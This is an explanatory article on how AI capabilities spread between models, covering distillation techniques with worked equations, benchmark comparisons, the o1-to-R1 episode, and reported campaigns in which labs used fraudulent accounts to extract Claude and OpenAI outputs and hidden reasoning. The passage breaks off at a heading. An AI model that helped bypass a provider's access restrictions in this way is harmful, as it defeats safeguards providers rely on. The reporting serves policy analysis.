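# How capability gains in new AI models spread to older models and to human work

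## What does it mean for a capability gain to diffuse?

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the AI model that first had it to other models, and to the people and organisations that use them. After a laboratory releases a model that can do something no earlier model could, rival developers try to build the same ability into their own models, sometimes by training them on the new model's answers. Programmers write software that helps models already in use do more, and companies reorganise work around the new tools. The speed of diffusion affects how long a laboratory's lead lasts and how much time everyone else has to prepare after a dangerous ability appears.

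People tend to describe several different processes as older models or slower laboratories "catching up", and evidence for one process is often no evidence for another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers make and test models.

### How developers build and test a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, while developers of closed models keep them private and sell access, often through an API, an interface that other programs can call.

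Most of what a model knows comes from pretraining, in which the developer feeds it large amounts of text and adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next token more accurately. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further.

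Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler way to do that. The developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their faults. Guo and colleagues argue that answers written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that hard problems require.

In reinforcement learning the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek's R1 model, the team sampled 16 answers to each question and rewarded correct final answers (and, separately, the required format). The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

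$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a normalized score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The weights are then adjusted to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally and a way to check its results, but it doesn't need worked solutions.

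A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. A coding harness lets a model open files, run tests, read the error messages and try again, without any change to its weights. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. A benchmark score measures how a model performs in a particular harness under particular conditions, even when a chart shows only the model's name.

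### From o1-preview to R1 to Qwen2.5

One episode from 2024 and 2025 contains nearly every form of diffusion, and public documents date each of its steps.

On 12 September 2024 the American laboratory OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model. *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (OpenAI, 2024) presented it as the first of a series trained to spend more time thinking before answering. Such a model writes a long reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards an answer, tries other approaches and corrects its mistakes. On 19 September Alibaba (2024) announced Qwen2.5, a family of more than 100 models, many with open weights.

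DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Like o1-preview, R1 reasoned at length. DeepSeek published its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them, including commercially (DeepSeek, 2025). The same day, it released six smaller models, made by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples. An intermediate version of R1 had generated roughly 600,000 of these examples, which were reasoning traces with correct answers. Four of the six models started from Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models.

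Qwen2.5 was four months older than R1 but a week younger than o1-preview, so whether DeepSeek improved "an older model" depends on whether Qwen2.5 is compared with R1 or o1-preview. These are release dates, so the 130 days are the gap between two public launches, not between the dates when each laboratory first had the ability. OpenAI's announcement already gave test results for a successor still in development.

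### Four things "catching up" can mean

When an older model is reported to do what only a newer one could, its weights may be unchanged, with the improvement coming only from the software around them: a better harness, fuller instructions, or more attempts. A test of this would run the same version of the weights on the same tasks with the old software and the new. Guo and colleagues give a small example with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that predates o1-preview. It solved 9.3% of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem and took the most common one, the score rose to 13.4%. The whole gain came from the procedure, and GPT-4o still scored far below R1's 79.8%.

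An old base model can also be trained further, but this changes its weights, so the result is strictly a new model. Someone who downloaded Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024 still has a file without R1's style of reasoning, and must download DeepSeek's version to get it. Open weights let outsiders do this kind of training, and Alibaba counted over 50,000 models based on its Qwen series by September 2024. With a closed model, only the developer can retrain the weights or permit others to do so. Comparing the model before and after shows whether the further training helped. To learn which part of the training helped, a researcher needs a second copy of the same base model, trained differently. DeepSeek made that comparison with Qwen2.5-32B, training one copy on the R1 examples and another by reinforcement learning alone, and the first copy did better.

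In many charts of AI progress, though, "catching up" means that a newer, cheaper model reaches the score an expensive one set earlier, while no older model improves. To support such a claim, the two models must reach the same score under the same conditions, and their cost figures must count the same things. The costs are easy to get wrong. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, but that figure covers only reinforcement learning and creating the training data. It excludes the pretraining of V3, the model R1 is built on. The price a company charges per token is different again, because it also depends on the company's margin.

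Finally, people can get more out of a model without any change to its weights or software. Guo and colleagues found that R1 did worse when the prompt included worked examples, which users commonly gave earlier models. They advise users to state the problem directly and specify the form of the answer. A user who learns this gets better results from the same model. Benchmark scores don't normally reflect the improvement, because the people running the benchmark fix the prompt. The evidence has to come from the work people do with the model, ideally from a trial in which everyone gets the same model and a randomly chosen half are trained to use it.

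### Transfer, replication and adoption

An improvement can come from transfer, replication, or adoption, and knowing what improved is not enough to tell which. In transfer, a later model learns from a stronger one, usually through distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that "distillation" once meant only training the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution, which an API does not reveal. In replication, another team works out the method and uses it to train its own model. In adoption, more people use an existing model, as they did when they downloaded R1 or opened DeepSeek's chat application.

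Two models can fall in the same category under the earlier distinctions and still differ under these, as DeepSeek's two copies of Qwen2.5-32B did. Both were old base models that DeepSeek trained further. One acquired its reasoning by transfer from R1, and the other by the method DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, in which no teacher supplied answers.

The step from o1-preview to R1 is harder to classify. DeepSeek describes it as replication, and the method in its paper does not require a teacher. To test the method on a model that could not have seen o1's reasoning, the team applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which dates from August 2024, the month before o1-preview. The trained model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruct version. This is decent evidence that long reasoning can emerge without traces from o1, but it cannot show that R1 itself learned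 nothing from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI models, which may have passed on knowledge indirectly, though they say they did not include such data on purpose. More seriously, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing the API's restrictions to extract hidden reasoning traces, according to Interconnects.

A lab can also help its rivals without their copying anything. Every rival learned from OpenAI's announcement that training a model to think for longer improves results, and knowing that something can be done changes how a team searches for it. If I were free to define the term, I would still count this as replication, because most of the work remains after the hint.

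Researchers can settle such a case with training records, the teacher's access logs, or an experiment that removes the teacher. Dates alone are not enough, because a four-month gap is consistent with either explanation.

### Time lag and score gap

Two measures describe how far one group of models trails another. The time lag is the time between the first model to reach a given score and the later group's first model to reach it. The score gap is the difference between the two groups' best scores on the same date. An invented example shows how far they can diverge:

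| Month | Leader's best score | Followers' best score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| September | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| October | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| December | 70 | 60 | 10 |

The leader reaches a score of 50 in January and the followers reach it in September, so the time lag at that score is eight months. At 60 the lag is only two months, because the leader jumps past 60 in October and the followers reach it in December. The lag at 70 is not yet known, but it is more than two months. The score gap falls to zero in September, so an observer that month would report that the lead had vanished. By October the gap is back at 20, although the followers have not become any worse.

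The choice of test matters as much. DeepSeek advertised R1 as on a par with o1, the full model that followed o1-preview, and the two were nearly level on AIME 2024. Results differed on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that R1 brought the same kind of ability, capable reasoning, to open-weight models after four months, but that no open-weight model had reached o1's level on WeirdML after eleven.

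### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best models then score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

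The index rests on a formula from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score on WeirdML from 39% to 59%, and on ARC-AGI from 25% to 72%.

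Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the known scores. A model rates as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as hard if capable models do badly on it. Each rating depends on the other, but overlaps between the tests that models took determine the values. If model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them and makes all three tests comparable. Many such links are needed because most scores are missing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

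The formula uses only the differences between capability and difficulty, so its predictions would stay the same if every model and every benchmark gained ten points, or if all the differences were doubled and all the slopes halved. Epoch sets the scale by convention, placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. One point means only a twentieth of the distance between those two models. For every other model, Epoch gives a 90% credible interval, the range that holds the true value with 90% probability if the statistical model is right.

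Epoch gives o1-preview an ECI score of 134 and the largest general Qwen2.5 model, released within a week of it, a score of 127. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a difficulty of 130, the formula gives expected scores of about 70% and 35%. With the same slope and a difficulty of 145.4, the expected scores are 8% and 2%. The gap in percentage points can therefore vary with the choice of benchmark even when the ECI gap is the same.

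ECI assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is false but adopt for simplicity. Some Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than it predicted on one that involves images. The scores that Epoch collects from outside sources also come from different harnesses, so differences in software can account for part of a difference in ECI. Both problems affect how well ECI measures diffusion. A student model that has learned its teacher's mathematics and little else may match the teacher on AIME but still score many points lower on ECI.

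## How does training on a stronger model's outputs pass on its abilities?

In distillation, a student model can learn only from the teacher outputs that its developer records. These may be the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, the text it writes, or its scores for text the student has written. Each type of output carries different information, so the same teacher can produce quite different students.

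### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out to move what a large, slow network had learned into a small one. A network of this kind gives each possible output a raw score, called a logit. It then turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, and a temperature $T$ controls how evenly it spreads them:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

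At $T=1$ these are the ordinary probabilities, and a higher temperature flattens them. Flattening helps because trained networks put nearly all the probability on one output, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains, which hides what they have learned about the others. The student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts. With $p$ for the teacher, $q$ for the student, $c$ for the correct output and $\lambda$ for the weight on imitation, it is:

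$$L = (1-\lambda)\left(-\log q_c^{(1)}\right) + \lambda\, T^2 \left(-\sum_k p_k^{(T)} \log q_k^{(T)}\right)$$

The first part falls as the student gives the correct output more probability, and the second falls as the student's whole distribution approaches the teacher's. The second part's influence on the student's weights shrinks as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps changes in temperature from altering the balance between the two parts.

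Suppose a language model must continue "The capital of Australia is" with one of three tokens. The teacher's logits are 6, 4 and 0, the student's are 4, 1 and 1, and the temperature is 2.

| Token | Teacher, $T=1$ | Teacher, $T=2$ | Student, $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 87.9% | 70.5% | 69.1% |
| Sydney | 11.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| banana | 0.2% | 3.5% | 15.4% |

At $T=1$ the student gives Canberra 90.9%, so the first part of the loss is only 0.095. Ordinary training has little left to correct, and it would lower the probabilities of Sydney and banana equally. The sum in the second part is 0.811, while a student that matched the teacher exactly would get 0.714. To close that gap, the student must raise Sydney's probability and lower banana's. It learns that Sydney is a reasonable mistake and banana isn't, which it couldn't learn from a list of correct answers. With $\lambda = 0.5$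 the whole loss is $0.5 \times 0.095 + 0.5 \times 4 \times 0.811 \approx 1.67$.

To do this with a language model, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary, and both models must divide text into the same tokens. Laboratories can meet both conditions with their own models, but a customer who sees only the teacher's text has to train on that text instead.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

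The developer collects questions, has the teacher write a reasoning trace and an answer to each, throws out unusable ones, and fine-tunes the student to predict what remains. For a question $x$ and the teacher's tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the loss is:

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training now treats each token the teacher happened to write as the only correct one, so a single sample loses the information about Sydney and banana. Sampling the teacher many times recovers some of it.

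Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a training dataset from a stronger model's answers. In each, they generated 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. Asking fewer questions and taking up to 16 answers to each worked about as well as asking more questions. Removing suspect answers did not significantly improve results, which is easier to explain if the student model is mostly learning a way of working rather than facts and solutions. Their final dataset had 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science.

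The student also copies things its developer doesn't want. Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude. *Olmo 3* (2025), which openly documents a model's training, describes removing examples that mentioned other model developers, as well as traces with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values.

### Letting the student write and the teacher score

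Fine-tuning on finished text creates a mismatch between training and use that researchers call exposure bias. The student learns to predict each token after a passage that the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own writing, mistakes included, and its training included no examples of how to do that. If a student strayed from the kind of text it had trained on once every 200 tokens, on average, it would have less than a 1% chance of completing a 1,000-token trace without straying.

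On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by letting the student write. The teacher then reads the student's text and computes the probability it would have given to each token. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{student}}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\sum_v \pi_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}\right]$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and every probability depends on the question and the text so far. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. Because the student's own probabilities weight the sum, it grows large when the student favours tokens that the teacher finds unlikely. Hinton's loss uses the teacher's probabilities as weights and so grows large when the student neglects something the teacher favours. A student too small to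 copy everything can still score well on reverse KL by doing fewer things in the teacher's way. Not everyone prefers it: the developers of *Micius-Flash* (2026) used forward KL, with the teacher's weights.

In practice the developer can get by with the tokens the student actually wrote. Each token gets a score of

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 50% and the teacher only 5%, the score is −2.3 and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gave it 80%, the score is +0.47. Every token gets its own score, whereas the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used on R1-Zero gives one reward for an entire answer. The teacher only has to supply one number per token, and *Motif 3* (2026) used nothing else from its teacher.

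By 2026 laboratories were using this method with several teachers at once. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the version that Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. The developer first fine-tunes a base model on a broad set of examples. It then makes the teachers by training copies of this model with reinforcement learning, each in a different subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. Finally, the fine-tuned model, now the student, answers questions from all the subjects, and the teacher for each subject scores the answers token by token. *MOPD-Router* (2026) also lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models whose developers adopted the approach.

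Ma and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on the same teachers' text, starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured how much of the gap between the student's starting score and each teacher's score the training closed. In instruction following, fine-tuning closed the whole gap. In software engineering, where a task can run to 50 rounds of interaction, fine-tuning closed 65% and on-policy distillation closed 95%. This fits exposure bias, since longer tasks give the student more chances to stray, but the result comes from one student model and one software engineering test. On-policy distillation also needed far fewer training samples than reinforcement learning on all subjects together, but that count excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teachers.

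*Open-MOPD* (2026) found that a student learning from several teachers absorbed some subjects much better than others, even when every question went to the right teacher. One reason is that the loss adds up over tokens, so a subject with long answers gets a larger share of the training than its share of the questions.

These teachers are retrained copies of the model the student started from. So when a laboratory is reported to use on-policy distillation, we can infer little from that about whether it learned anything from a rival.

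### What reasoning traces changed

Training on another company's outputs had a poor reputation before 2025. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers for their 2023 paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, and found that the models mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Human raters often judged the imitations about as good as the original, but tests of knowledge and problem-solving showed little improvement outside the tasks covered in training.

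A reasoning trace shows the student model steps that a finished answer usually leaves out, such as trying a case, noticing an error and going back. The student may be able to manage each of these steps even when it can't go straight from question to answer. Guha and colleagues credit the release of Gemini, QwQ and R1, which showed users long traces, with making this kind of training possible for small models.

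Six models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs were the first prominent demonstration that this kind of training can pass on a stronger model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores of the four that began as Qwen2.5 models. The benchmarks include MATH, a set of competition problems mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

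| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

To see what distillation added, one also needs the score of a Qwen model that never saw R1's traces. Guha and colleagues tested one at the 7B size, alongside R1's student and their own OpenThinker3-7B:

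| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untreated | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 88.0% | 33.2% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% |

OpenThinker3-7B is the cleaner comparison because it was trained from the untreated model in the first row, whereas R1's 7B student was trained from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. The untreated model solved about one AIME problem in seven, and OpenThinker3 solved more than two in three. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump for a different base model, from 10% on AIME for Llama 3.1 8B to 50.4% for its R1-distilled version.

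The GPQA figures are less reliable. R1's 7B student scored 33.2% in Guha and colleagues' tests, 49.1% in Epoch AI's table and 54.4% in the tests for *Olmo 3*. OpenThinker3 beat it by about 20 points in Guha and colleagues' tests but trailed it by nearly seven in the *Olmo 3* tests. Differences in the software that runs the test and extracts the answers can evidently outweigh the difference between two students. The untreated model's 24.6% is about what guessing among four options would give, so it may partly reflect answers that the grading software couldn't read.

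Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, also calculate that distilling an 8B model takes over 2,000 times less computation than training one from scratch. The comparison leaves out the student's own pretraining. Their student began as Qwen3-8B, which they estimate took $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations to pretrain. Distillation added about $8.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.05%. Adding reasoning took so little computation only because Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen3-8B.

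### Why small students lose science before mathematics

GPQA scores fall much faster than MATH scores as the student model gets smaller. The 1.5B model's MATH score is 86% of R1's. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, its margin above guessing is 19% of R1's. For the 7B model, the figures are 95% and 52%.

Part of the explanation is that MATH is too easy to show the loss. On AIME, another math benchmark, the 1.5B student's score is only 36% of R1's. Distillation also had less to add on MATH, because the 7B model already solved about 70% of it beforehand.

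The rest probably comes from facts. A competition problem usually states the facts the solver needs, and a modest number of techniques is enough to solve many such problems. But a model that never stored the relevant property may be unable to answer a question about a chemical reaction, however carefully it reasons. Traces are a poor source of such facts. Epoch AI estimates that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, less than a three-thousandth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain R1's base model. The student must therefore rely on facts it learned in its own pretraining, and a smaller model can store fewer of them.

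This would also explain why even the 32B student loses nine points on GPQA. Wani and colleagues put an updated version of R1 at 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model's weights. R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token, close to the student's total, but the idle ones can still store facts.

A student model's size limits what it can learn, even with better training signals. *Dr. OPD* (2026) reports that ordinary on-policy distillation from a 4B Qwen3 model into a 1.7B one left a substantial gap between student and teacher. Students the same size as their teacher came close to it or surpassed it. Adding a reward for correct final answers helped small students further, and in some cases they surpassed the larger teacher. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could capture the same broad set of abilities.

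### Three commercial teachers and a small student

R1 shows its reasoning in full. Companies that sell closed models usually hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, partly to make copying harder. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues tested how much a student can still learn from such models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Besides MATH, they used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 5,238 questions for training and 1,319 for testing.

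| What the student trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash outputs | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 outputs | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini outputs | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Allouah and colleagues conclude that student models learn less from summaries than from full traces, but still a fair amount, and that they generally learn least from bare answers. It is hard to say how much less they learn from summaries, because the paper calls the commercial models' outputs "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another. As a rough comparison, the same student reached about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH in the main experiment, where it learned from the full traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much weaker open model. So this student learned about as much from the commercial outputs, whether traces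 or summaries, as from the complete reasoning of a 7B model. Lambert argues that without a model's actual reasoning tokens the data "would be very hard to train on". That seems too strong, at least for grade-school arithmetic.

The GSM8K score of 0.76% in the first row of the table means ten correct answers out of 1,319, which is too low to be a believable measure of how well a 3B model does arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B is a base model, so it may keep generating text after the answer, or put the answer where the grading software doesn't check.

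Training on only questions and final answers should correct misplaced answers, since it shows the student what an answer looks like. On MATH, this training alone added ten points and the teachers' outputs added another one to five, so most of the apparent gain needed no reasoning from the teacher. On GSM8K, the same training added fewer than three points, so misplaced answers explain little of the 50-point gain.

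But training on bare answers also teaches the student to reply at once, so the 3.43% measures how well it does arithmetic without writing out any steps. The figures don't show how well the original model would do if it wrote out its steps and ended with a clearly marked answer. A fair baseline would test the untouched model with a few worked solutions in its prompt, but the description of the experiment doesn't include one. Until someone runs that test, the gain of more than 50 points is an upper limit on what the teachers passed on. Some of the gain probably comes from arithmetic that Llama learned in pretraining but didn't use when it replied at once, since five thousand word problems are not much material for learning arithmetic from scratch.

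### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

The choice of teacher matters a great deal, but a teacher's own strength is a bad guide to how well its students will do. Guha and colleagues tried three teachers on the same questions: R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a test built from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics examples averaged 44.2% across the benchmarks, against 41.6% for students of R1. With programming examples, the averages were 44.2% and 42.3%. Students of Phi-4-reasoning-plus did much worse, at around 30%.

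QwQ-32B and the student both come from the Qwen family, and a student may learn more easily from a teacher whose writing is similar to its own. Li, Zuo and colleagues found support for this in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). In one comparison, the teacher with the lower benchmark scores produced the better student, and that teacher's most likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start of training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses the same kind of overlap to choose between teachers.

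Distillation can fail even when the teacher and student come from the same model family. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics teacher of their Qwen3-30B student with the larger, stronger Qwen3-235B. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had before any distillation. With the original teacher, a retrained copy of the student, it had reached 65.3%. When they used a variant of the loss based on the large model's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell below 1%. The student's initial KL divergence from the large model was almost five times its divergence from the retrained copy, so most of what it wrote received low scores from the large model. Ma and colleagues left the other settings unchanged, and gentler training might have avoided the collapse. When they retrained the teachers from the improved student, this second round of stronger teachers produced a better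 student.

Training on a stronger model's outputs can also stop helping. *Olmo 3* reports that a model already fine-tuned on traces from QwQ-32B and R1 got worse when traces from Qwen3-32B were added. The same traces helped when the developers paired each one with an answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and trained the model to prefer the better of the two. The 7B version's score on AIME 2025 rose from 57.6% to 62.7%. Lambert, who cites both projects, says their developers have struggled to update their recipes to the strongest teachers. In his account, distillation gives a model some initial ability at a new kind of task, and a long stretch of reinforcement learning has to follow.

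### Narrow gains that look broad

Developers usually advertise a distilled reasoning model with its scores in mathematics, programming and science, which are also the subjects of its training examples. *Olmo 3* reports results on a wider set of tests, including ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles), IFEval (following instructions such as a word limit) and PopQA (facts about people and things, many of them obscure).

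| Test | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | OpenThinker3-7B | OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.2% | 57.2% | 73.1% | 57.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 26.1% | 34.9% | 22.4% | 57.9% |
| IFEval | 59.6% | 51.7% | 42.5% | 77.9% |
| PopQA | 12.8% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 20.8% |

OpenThinker3 and Olmo 3 perform equally well on AIME, and Nvidia's Nemotron model scores far higher than both. But Nemotron comes last on the logic puzzles and at following instructions. Epoch AI raises the related worry that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

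The fourth column suggests that distillation itself is not the cause. Olmo 3 7B also learned from other models' traces at this stage, but its 2.27 million examples covered ordinary conversation, precise instructions and safety as well as mathematics and code. Its developers tested the types of data one at a time on an earlier model. Adding instruction-following examples to a small reasoning dataset raised IFEval from 35.7% to 70.4%, left the MATH score unchanged, and lowered a programming score from 35.4% to 25.0%. The largest gain was in instruction following, but some other scores also rose, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, which went from 52.4% to 64.1%. A developer who wants a student model with broad abilities therefore has good reason to train it on the teacher's answers to a broad range of questions.

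A wider training mixture seems to help less with recall of obscure facts. Olmo 3 7B scored only 20.8% on PopQA after training on the wide mixture, and later preference training and reinforcement learning added just three points.

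## How much of rival laboratories' catching up comes from distillation?

American AI companies, and since September 2026 three US security agencies, say that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier in large part by training on American models' outputs. The Chinese government rejects the charge, and some Western researchers who train models themselves think the effect is overstated. Hardly anyone disputes that some of this distillation happens, but there is disagreement about how much later the Chinese laboratories would have reached the same level without it. Counting copied answers does not show how long that delay would have been. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they commit to new restrictions.

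Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee. The accusations are that competitors distil models in breach of the providers' terms.

### What the accusers have published

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had identified the three laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from what other companies saw on their own platforms. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and multi-step tasks,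 where Claude was strongest. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

If Anthropic read its logs correctly, this is good evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs in bulk, but much weaker evidence of what they gained. Anthropic was unusually well placed to estimate the benefit to MiniMax because it detected the campaign before MiniMax had launched the model it was training, yet its post gives no estimate. In the post, Anthropic asserts that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, while arguing for export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

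SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, describes a later accusation by Anthropic, which attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified these counts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, posted on 30 September, describes an effort since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core cluster to people linked to Moonshot.

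*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, makes the boldest claim. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of running such campaigns and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but a company can collect a great deal of data this way and still owe most of its performance to something else.

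Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but then that part of the list doesn't help explain how R1 caught up with o1 in January 2025. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect.

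Chinese documents provide evidence that doesn't depend on American logs. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. So the practice is common, and some researchers publish their methods. But these projects were small or had a narrow purpose, and they provide little evidence of how much American models contributed to the companies' best models.

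### The replies, and the timing

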